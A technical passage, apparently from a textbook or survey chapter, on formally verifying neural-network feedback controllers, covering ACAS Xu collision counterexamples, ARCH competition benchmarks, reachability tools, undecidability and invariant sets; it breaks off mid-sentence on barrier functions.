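The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers then compressed an early version of the table into 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. These are the networks from the verification competition.

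The system receives seven quantities. Five of them are inputs to a network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading as seen from the aircraft with the system (the ownship), and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, and repeats the process every second.

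*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT-based verifier of the same name and used it to check ten input-output properties of these networks. The third property, φ₃, requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. The verifier proved it for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether.

The property covers only a small part of collision avoidance. It applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the ownship is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. The aircraft are then approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, and they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.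 The proof is correct, but if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, no advice at that point can prevent a near mid-air collision.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the complete loop avoids near mid-air collisions. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows all advice exactly and immediately. Any collision under these conditions is due to the advice or to the limits on how the ownship can turn.

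Their method uses state quantisation. Before the state reaches a network, they round the positions, speeds and heading to a grid, so all states in one grid cell receive the same advice. Checking what a network does on infinitely many inputs then takes only a finite number of ordinary evaluations. The size and type of the network hardly matter, because the method does not analyse its layers.

The search runs backwards in time:

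1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the advice in force during that second. This step is exact, because the equations of motion are linear as long as the turn rate is fixed.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network, run on the rounded values, really gives that advice.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the loop cannot reach that near-collision. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, the quantised loop has a collision.

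A collision in the quantised loop may be a side effect of rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof for the quantised loop or with a real counterexample for the original one.

### Four collisions

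The first attempt covered the full operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. With a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 sets of near-collision states to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran publish four encounters in full, two from this attempt and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges:

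| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ordered as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 |
| Fast ownship, altitudes converging | 964 | 1,198 | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 |

In the first encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or additional advice not to turn. The third encounter counts as a near mid-air collision by less than two feet, so it is better evidence that the system lacks a safety proof than that it is dangerous.

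The tail chase is more worrying. The intruder comes from behind, nearly ten times as fast as the ownship, on a path that the ownship has already cleared. The published starting values imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. The system advises flying straight for seven seconds. It then orders a weak right turn and repeats the order for 47 seconds, with stronger turns near the end. These turns bring the ownship back into the intruder's path.

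A single gentle right turn with the intruder ten miles behind looks harmless, and an input-output property that forbids it would be hard to justify. The harm comes from dozens of such turns in a row. Bak and Tran add that a common way of evaluating collision avoidance systems can hide this behaviour. Evaluators simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of near-collisions. A system can reduce the total and still cause near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

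The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this causes the failure in the 159-second encounter with the slow intruder. For more than a minute the system advises a weak left turn, while the intruder moves round until it is almost exactly behind. The angle then goes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, so the networks' input jumps by almost 359 degrees although the intruder's actual direction changes by just over one. At that moment the advice switches from weak left to strong right.

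One second later the angle is negative again, yet the strong right turns continue until the near-collision, probably because the previous advice determines which network the system uses next. *Reluplex* reports that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so a single odd reading can have a lasting effect. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by removing the jump and repeating the encounter, and Bak and Tran present the jump only as the probable cause.

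### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded with a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they searched speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found the encounter at 964 feet per second.

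The proof applies to the quantised loop, not the original networks, which may give different advice from the rounded version near the edge of a grid cell. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that quantisation verifies only a surrogate for the real system. They are right if the aircraft carries the original networks, but engineers could instead build the rounding step into the product, and the proof would then apply to the controller that flies. Bak and Tran recommend this for certification and expect it to reduce performance only slightly.

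The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could in principle enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran write that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they did not do this.

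### What 1.5 million simulations miss

The designers of the compressed networks had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 200 batches of that size under their own ideal assumptions, drawing the starting states evenly from the operating range. In 100 batches both aircraft were at the same altitude, and in the other 100 their altitudes were converging.

At the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. In these cases, the ownship's speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the slow and fast aircraft, but the numbers match the published encounters.) With converging altitudes, a batch contained only 0.07 near-collisions on average. A team that ran a single batch of this kind would most likely have seen none and might have concluded that the system was safe.

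The simulations were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. With converging altitudes, simulated near-collisions occurred only at ownship speeds up to 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have approved the system for all speeds above 500.

These networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence against any system now in service. They do show that networks can satisfy φ₃ and still steer one aircraft into another. Property φ₃ does not apply to any of the four encounters, because the ownship flies below 980 feet per second in each.

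### One network, two loops, two verdicts

The safety verdict on a feedback loop can change while the network stays the same, so safety is not a property of the network alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks where this happens, both from the 2026 ARCH competition, an annual comparison of tools for closed loops.

The first is an inverted pendulum, a weight on a rod that a motor holds up from below. It starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) from upright. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and keeps its command constant between readings. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that this loop meets the requirement.

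A fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse continuous feedback, in which the command follows the state at every instant. It reported that the requirement fails. Both verdicts can be correct, because the two loops are different systems. A simulated run from one corner of the starting set is still above 1 radian after half a second, so the failure is not a side effect of over-approximation.

Surprisingly, more frequent updates made the result worse here. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states the usual expectation that they improve control but make proofs harder, because approximation errors accumulate over more steps. Sasaki and colleagues do not give a reason for the worse result. One possibility is that a held command, which is always slightly out of date, keeps applying torque after a fresh reading would have reduced it, bringing the pendulum below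 the limit sooner. Whatever the cause, a proof for one kind of timing does not carry over to another, even when the other looks like an improvement.

The second benchmark, VerticalCAS, concerns climbing and descending. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the benchmark's networks as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. Every second, one of nine networks gives the pilot an advisory, such as "do not descend". The pilot can respond with different accelerations. After "do not descend", the options are an upward acceleration of 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft must remain more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

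The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is sinking towards it. The competition tested four rates of descent and two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the worst. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every case:

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | falsified |
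| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the system meets the requirement depends on how strongly the pilot responds. Suppose the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the advice is "do not descend" for the first three seconds. With the middle response, the gap shrinks to 111.2 and then 102.8 feet before it begins to widen. With the weakest response, it shrinks to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet, which breaks the requirement, even though the two accelerations differ by only 4% of g.

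A proof for the middle response shows that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot behaves as assumed. It does not establish the full requirement, which covers every response the pilot may choose. Engineers who use such a proof therefore need evidence about pilots as well as about the network.

### The case for input-output checks

Defenders of input-output checks can accept all of this and still argue for running them. Current tools can usually check a property of a network as small as those of ACAS Xu in seconds or minutes. The checks also need no plant model, which may be expensive to build and is never exact. If engineers later find that they had the pendulum's friction wrong, they have to repeat the closed-loop proof, but a proof that the torque command never exceeds the motor's limit still stands.

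The checks also find real faults. One property in *Reluplex* requires that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeat that advice or choose "clear of conflict". After eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already given signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining the network.

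A failed check is not always a fault. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reported a result. The researchers judged this acceptable because it came from the networks' bias towards repeating the previous advice. That judgement is reasonable for a single evaluation, but in the loop the same bias may have prolonged the wrong turn in the encounter with the slow intruder.

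Engineers can make input-output checks much more informative by deriving the condition from the plant. For the two-neuron loop, they could check whether 1.2x + u lies between −4 and 4 for every x between −4 and 4, and it does. This check still involves only one evaluation of the network, but it now includes the plant's equation. The same reasoning applies in each later period, so a loop that starts in this range never leaves it. Teuber and colleagues derive conditions of this kind for much larger systems from existing safety proofs.

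## Reachable sets: where the loop can go within a given time

We could check in a single step that the two-neuron loop never leaves the range from −4 to 4 because we already had a suitable range. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, nobody can guess one. Many requirements also have a deadline, for example that the quadrotor reaches its target altitude within five seconds. Reachability analysis handles both problems by starting from a set of possible states and computing, period by period, where the loop can go.

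### What an engineer reads from the sets

The reachable set R(k) contains every state the loop can be in after k control periods. Everett defines it step by step:

R(0) = X₀,  R(k+1) = {f(x, π(x)) : x in R(k)},

where X₀ is the set of starting states. Suppose that the two-neuron loop starts between 0.5 and 1.5. The next state is 0.2x for x up to 1 and 1.2x − 1 above that, so we can work out the sets by hand:

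| Control periods | Reachable set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.004 to 0.032 |

These four lines give several quantities that control engineers normally estimate from simulations. None of the sets includes a negative number, so the loop does not overshoot its target. After three periods, every trajectory is within 0.05 of the target, which gives a settling time. If the machine has a mechanical stop at 2, the state stays at least 0.5 away from it. These results hold for all starting states between 0.5 and 1.5.

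For most loops, a tool can compute only an over-approximation of each set, so the overshoot may look larger than it is, the settling time longer and the distance to the stop smaller. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the tool checks that the computed set lies inside the goal. To prove safety, it checks that none of the computed sets touches an unsafe state. If one does, the verdict is "unknown". Since a real plant also moves between the controller's readings, tools for continuous-time plants compute sets that cover each whole control period.

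### Why the computed sets grow

The obvious method goes wrong almost at once for the two-neuron loop. It bounds the network's command over the current set, as in the CERN study, and then adds the effect of the plant. If x starts between 0.5 and 1, the network's command lies between −1 and −0.5, and 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Adding the two intervals gives a next state between −0.4 and 0.7.

| Control periods | True set | Computed interval | Width of the interval |
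|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.04 | −1.18 to 1.24 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.004 to 0.008 | −2.42 to 2.49 | 4.90 |

The lower end, −0.4, combines the plant term for x = 0.5 with the command for x = 1, but no single state produces both. After five periods, the computed interval extends beyond 5, where the actual loop would diverge, even though the true set has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original width.

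Near the target, the plant multiplies a deviation by 1.2 and the network subtracts the whole deviation, so the true width of the reachable set changes by a factor of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and adds their widths, which gives a factor of 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. It therefore misses the cancellation that feedback relies on, and a stronger controller makes the computed sets grow even faster.

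Everett reports that the effect can be large even when a network with only ten hidden neurons controls the force pushing a mass along a line. Two methods that analysed the network and the plant separately produced rectangles roughly 650,000 and 70,000 times larger than the smallest rectangle containing the simulated states.

Computed sets can also grow because of their shape. If a plant turns a square of states by 45 degrees in every period, the smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool stores only that box and repeats this every period, the sides grow sixteenfold in eight periods, although the true square is back where it started. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it matters for vehicles, whose heading changes as they move.

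### Keeping the state and the command linked

A zonotope is a set that keeps track of where its uncertainty comes from. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1. For the two-neuron loop, we can write the starting states from 0.5 to 1 as x = 0.75 + 0.25β. The command is then u = −0.75 − 0.25β, with the same β, and the next state is

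1.2x + u = 0.15 + 0.05β.

This is the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, the exact answer.

The method loses some precision when a neuron can be either on or off. If x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, we write x = 1 + 0.5β, and the input of the second neuron is 0.5β, which can have either sign. The neuron's output lies between 0.25β and 0.25β + 0.25. A new symbol γ stands for the position in this band, and the next state becomes 0.325 + 0.35β + 0.125γ. This ranges from −0.15 to 0.8, while the true range is 0.1 to 0.8. The over-approximation is moderate, but every neuron that can be either on or off adds another symbol in every period.

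Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the symbols, so they can describe curved sets. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool CORA from the Technical University of Munich uses them for both the network and the plant and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

Taylor models serve a similar purpose for nonlinear plants. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the approximation error. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error of at most 0.0003 for angles up to 0.5 radians. The polynomial keeps the dependence on the starting state, and only the small remainder is treated as an independent interval. The tools JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines them with zonotopes for the network.

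CROWN-Reach instead uses the linear bounds of the α,β-CROWN verifier, and keeps them as functions of the state. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the two-neuron network satisfies

−x ≤ u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25.

Adding 1.2x gives a next state between 0.2x and 0.7x − 0.25, so the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The linear bounds are exact here, unlike the zonotope, because the upper and lower lines can have different slopes. In Everett's example, a method of this kind reduced the excess from 70,000 to about 1,600 and took 0.017 seconds.

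Splitting the starting set helps all of these methods. If we split the range [0.5, 1.5] at 1, the network is linear on each piece and the zonotope calculation becomes exact. In Everett's example, using 16 pieces reduced the excess from 1,600 to 34 in about a quarter of a second. But the number of pieces multiplies with each uncertain state variable, so cutting six variables into ten parts each gives a million pieces.

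An older approach avoids connecting two kinds of analysis by turning the network into part of the plant. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) rewrote each layer of a sigmoid network as a differential equation, which is possible because the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to relu, solves σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Existing tools for plants could then analyze the whole loop. The computing time grew only linearly with the number of layers.

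### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH competition runs these tools on the same hardware and the same benchmarks. In 2026, four tools tried 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the aim is to show what is possible and not to rank the tools. The table gives the time in seconds that three of them needed for a proof on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
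|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle: reach a target within 10 s | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum: stay within limits for 1 s | 4 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor: settle at an altitude within 5 s | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |
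| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | undecided | no result |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback, so it analyses different loops from the other tools, as with the single pendulum. It reported results for six instances and took 0.12 seconds for cruise control. Its result for a benchmark on controlling a rotating body is unclear, because the competition report lists the requirement as failed in its table but as verified in the accompanying text.

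Failures were usually quick to find. In the airplane benchmark, three tools took at most seven seconds to find that the aircraft leaves its permitted region within the first 0.7 seconds of flight. Because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors, CORA and JuliaReach instead compute a rigorous set around a single trajectory and check that this set leaves the permitted region.

The quadrotor results show how much a tool's performance depends on how it represents sets. The drone starts with each of its three positions and three velocities anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full set, and its proof covers only values between −0.004 and 0.004. If one tool returns "undecided", it is therefore worth trying another before redesigning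 the controller.

No tool solved spacecraft docking, in which the permitted speed rises with the distance to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The small margin at the start may also be a reason. A spacecraft at the nearest and fastest corner of the starting set is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, less than 2% below its limit of 0.403, so even slight over-approximation is enough to prevent a proof. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much larger margin, it proved the requirement in about seven seconds. CORA's sets also grew out of control, although the simulated trajectories looked stable.

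CORA's proof for CartPole covers a starting set with each side reduced to 40% of its original length, which in four dimensions leaves less than 3% of the original volume. An engineer who sees only the verdict "verified" could easily miss this restriction.

The networks in the competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, while verifiers for networks alone have handled one with 138 million parameters. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty of closed-loop proofs, because each one covers many evaluations in a row. The quadrotor's network has only 192 hidden neurons, but the loop evaluates it 50 times in five seconds, so the proof must cover 9,600 neuron evaluations and 50 steps of a nonlinear plant.

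Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 benchmarks and five tools, all of which except NNV returned in 2026. The returning tools' verdicts were almost unchanged after a year. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

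Engineers can also change the network instead of the tool. In the competition's navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. The organisers provide two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to what the network does at individual states. They trained the other on sets of states, adjusting the weights according to what the network does on each whole set.

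CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 135 seconds and 640 pieces for the ordinary controller, but only 22 seconds and 25 pieces for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. The set-trained controller was easier to verify with every tool that reported results for this benchmark, so its advantage does not depend on one method of analysis. A likely reason is that set-based training discourages large changes in the command across a small set of states, which also keeps the approximation errors small.

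The benchmark measures how easy the controllers are to verify, so it doesn't show whether the set-trained robot uses more energy or takes a longer path. A proof that takes seconds may justify a modest loss of performance in a new controller, but retraining a controller already in service means repeating all the other tests as well.

### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extend the branch-and-bound method of network verifiers to the complete loop. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, works as follows:

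1. Make one copy of the network and the plant for each control period and chain the copies together.
2. Bound every neuron and every nonlinear term of the plant from above and below by linear functions.
3. Carry these bounds through the chain, so that they limit a later state as a function of the starting state.
4. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, split the problem in two and repeat.

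The new element in step 2 is a way to treat plant terms like neurons. Take the term x² for x between 0 and 2. CLIPPER starts from upper and lower limits at a few grid points, here 0, 1 and 2. It then picks a slope and shifts a line with that slope until it clears all the limits. A slope of 2 gives

2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x.

Any slope gives valid bounds, so the algorithm can adjust the slopes to tighten the result. Splitting at x = 1 tightens it much more. On the piece from 0 to 1, a slope of 1 gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, and the gap between the lines falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

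In step 4, CLIPPER can split on whether a neuron is on or off, or on the value of a state variable at any point in the run. A verifier for a single network can split only the network's inputs or its neurons. Splitting partway through the run helps when the set starts small and the approximation becomes poor later. With the same number of pieces, allowing such splits made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks and took 15% to 25% more computing time.

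CLIPPER completed 10 of 12 test problems derived from the 2025 ARCH benchmarks, while CORA completed eight and immrax seven. No tool completed the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60 seconds. CORA was faster on the unicycle, taking 13 seconds against CLIPPER's 79, and on both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect is the likely reason, since CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes and these vehicles turn.

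The requirement was false for four of the 12 problems, and the researchers counted a tool as having completed one of these if it computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements.

These results also cannot be compared with those of the ARCH competition, because CLIPPER analyses a discrete-time version of each plant. It uses the forward Euler scheme, which replaces the continuous motion during a step of length Δt with a straight line, x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · (rate of change at x(k)). This can alter the system considerably. A frictionless mass on a spring with the equation x″ = −x keeps swinging with the same amplitude, but forward Euler with Δt = 0.5 multiplies the amplitude by 1.12 in every step and triples it in ten. Four requirements fail in the discrete-time comparison, but in 2026 several tools proved three of them for the continuous plants. An engineer who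 wants a guarantee for a physical machine would therefore also need a bound on the discretisation error.

### Working from both ends

Errors build up over a long forward analysis, so its last steps are the most difficult. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by also working backwards from the goal or the unsafe states.

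In the two-neuron loop, suppose the goal is to get within 0.05 of the target. Every state between −0.25 and 0.25 gets there in one period, since the loop divides it by five. Every state between −1 and 1 gets there in two. From the starting range of 0.5 to 1.5, one period leads to the range from 0.1 to 0.8. This range lies between −1 and 1, so one forward step is enough to prove that the loop reaches the goal after three periods.

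When the requirement is to reach a goal, the backward set may include only states that are certain to reach it, so the method underestimates the true set. Safety requires an overestimate instead, because the backward set must include every state that could reach an unsafe one. The loop is safe if all the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set does not touch any of the backward sets computed from those unsafe states.

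FABRIC finds the large sets by using optimisation to compute the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the loop could enter the unsafe set. The first answer is loose because the bounds on the plant and network have to cover the whole operating range. FABRIC then takes this answer as the new range, tightens the bounds and solves again, for at most ten rounds. On a benchmark with six state variables, the resulting set was more than 2,900 times smaller than an earlier method's.

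For the small sets, the best-performing variant draws sample states and keeps those that reach the goal. It then fits a large box inside the region they span. The samples can't prove that every state in the box reaches the goal, so FABRIC accepts the box only after a forward analysis confirms this.

The benefit depends on how hard the problem is. The researchers tested three benchmarks with networks of three sizes each. The table shows the times in seconds for the largest networks:

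| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone, both requirements | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Rotating body | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A single forward analysis settles both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle, but took about eight times as long on the easy cart problem and twice as long on the rotating body. On the unicycle, it replaced only the last three of 50 forward steps. Akinwande and colleagues chose how many steps to replace by hand and leave automating this to future work, so an engineer would currently have to experiment.

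### Why faster controllers are harder to verify

Approximation errors build up over more steps when the control period is short. CartPole has a control period of 0.02 seconds and a requirement that extends to ten seconds, so it involves 500 evaluations of the network. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools failed on it.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* measures the effect on an aircraft that taxis at five metres per second, steered by a network that works from camera images. The state consists of the sideways distance from the centre line and the heading. The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and recorded which cells the aircraft can move to from each. They then worked out from how many cells they could guarantee that it stays on the runway:

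| Readings per second | Cells with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

The loss from more frequent readings comes from the cells, not from the aircraft becoming less safe. If any state in a cell can cross into the next cell in one step, the analysis has to allow for a crossing at every step, wherever the aircraft was in the cell. At a heading error of 10 degrees, the real aircraft drifts sideways by less than a metre in one second. With cells at least 15 centimetres wide and 100 steps per second, the analysis allows it to move 15 metres.

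The researchers' solution is to remove the steps and let the command follow the state continuously. Tools for plants cannot handle a network in this form, so they replace it with a simpler controller in each cell,

u = Ax + b + e,

where A and b come from a linear fit to the network's commands and e can take any value in an interval that covers the observed differences. Because the aircraft may leave the cell during the analysis, the fit must also hold in a region around it. The researchers estimate this region from simulations and then compute the reachable set. If the set leaves the region, they enlarge it and start again. With this method, 84% of the cells had a guarantee.

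The weak point is the interval for e, which comes from samples. A proof requires the network's command to stay within the fitted band at every state in the region. This is an input-output property, which the researchers tried to verify with α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80% of the cells, neither tool could decide it, even when the researchers raised α,β-CROWN's time limit to 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network exceeded the band by around 5%. Widening all the bands by 10% lowered the share of guaranteed cells only slightly, to 83%. This is encouraging, but the 83% is a well-supported estimate, not a proof, until a tool confirms the bands.

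### What no algorithm can decide

All the proofs so far cover a fixed number of control periods. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every network and plant, whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state. This holds even for ReLU networks and the simplest possible plant.

The proof makes a feedback loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is already 0, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. These machines can carry out any computation, and it has long been known that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

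The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁. For each line ℓ, a few neurons compute

z = relu(p − ℓ + 1),  a = relu(z − 2·relu(z − 1)).

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ is "add 1 to c₀", the network adds a to both c₀ and p, which changes them only if the machine is at line ℓ. For a jump, the expression relu(a − c₀) is 1 only if the machine is at line ℓ and the counter is 0, and the network uses it to change p to the new line number.

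The network contains such a group of neurons for every instruction, and one evaluation carries out one step of the machine. The plant takes the network's output as its next state. If "unsafe" means that p has reached the stop line, the loop becomes unsafe exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided safety for all loops could therefore also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, and no algorithm can do that.

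The proof needs only a single starting state and networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. With more inputs and outputs, one hidden layer is enough. Restricting engineers to shallow networks or simple plants would not remove the problem.

The theorem does not apply to bounded time. For a fixed number of periods, a ReLU network and a piecewise linear plant turn a starting set with flat sides into a finite collection of such sets. An algorithm can compute them all and compare them with the unsafe states, although this may take a very long time. If the algorithm does this for one period, then two, and so on, it will eventually find an unsafe state if the loop can reach one, but it will run forever if the loop is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a broader class of plants, including those that switch between several linear rules.

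For nonlinear plants or smooth networks, an exact answer may be difficult to find even for a short run. To show that an algorithm can decide properties of a single evaluation of any sigmoid network, Ivanov and colleagues had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory. Practical tools avoid this problem by over-approximating the reachable set.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that succeeds on every loop, but safety for all time can still be proved for some loops. The two-neuron loop, for example, has a proof for unlimited time, based on a range that it never leaves.

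## Invariant sets: safety with no time limit

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The range from −4 to 4 is such a set for the two-neuron loop. Reachability analysis follows a loop forward for a finite number of control periods, and its guarantee covers only those periods. An invariant set gives a guarantee with no time limit, and an engineer can check it by examining a single control period.

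### From one step to all steps

In discrete time, a set S is invariant if

f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S,

where f is the plant model and π the controller. To prove that a loop is safe, S must also contain every starting state and no unsafe state. The rest is induction. The state is in S at the first reading. If it is in S at any reading, the one-step condition puts it in S at the next. It is therefore in S at every reading, however long the loop runs.

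Approximation errors cannot build up, because the analysis never passes a computed set on to the next period. The reachability proof for the quadrotor had to cover 50 consecutive evaluations of the network, while an invariance check covers one. But the check must succeed everywhere in S, which is usually much larger than the set of starting states.

### Output limits that depend on the input

For the two-neuron loop, the interval from −r to r is invariant if 1.2x + u stays between −r and r for every x in the interval. Solving for the command gives

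−r − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ r − 1.2x.

This is an input-output property of the network. The plant appears only in the limits, which change with the state. For r = 4 they are:

| State x | Lowest safe command | Highest safe command | Network's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.2 | 2.8 | −1 |
| 4 | −8.8 | −0.8 | −1 |

The network passes at these four states and at every other state between −4 and 4. It fails for r = 6, because at x = 6 the command must be −1.2 or lower and the network gives −1. It fails in the same way for every r above 5 and passes for every r up to 5.

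Once engineers know an invariant set, they can prove a closed-loop property with a tool that checks only single evaluations of the network. The limit on the output must vary with x, because almost any command is safe at x = 0, but at x = 4 the network must push back with at least 0.8.

A disturbance makes the condition stricter, because it must hold for every value the disturbance can take. Suppose the disturbance adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to the state in each period. The interval from −r to r is now invariant only for r between 0.125 and 4.5. The upper limit falls because the motor must use some of its strength to counter the disturbance. There is now a lower limit because the disturbance keeps pushing the state away from the target.

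### Barrier functions

With several state variables, it is convenient to describe the set by a function h that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside, including at every unsafe state. If h also meets a condition that keeps the loop inside, it is a barrier function. For the range from −4 to 4, h(x) = 16 − x² works. In discrete time the condition is

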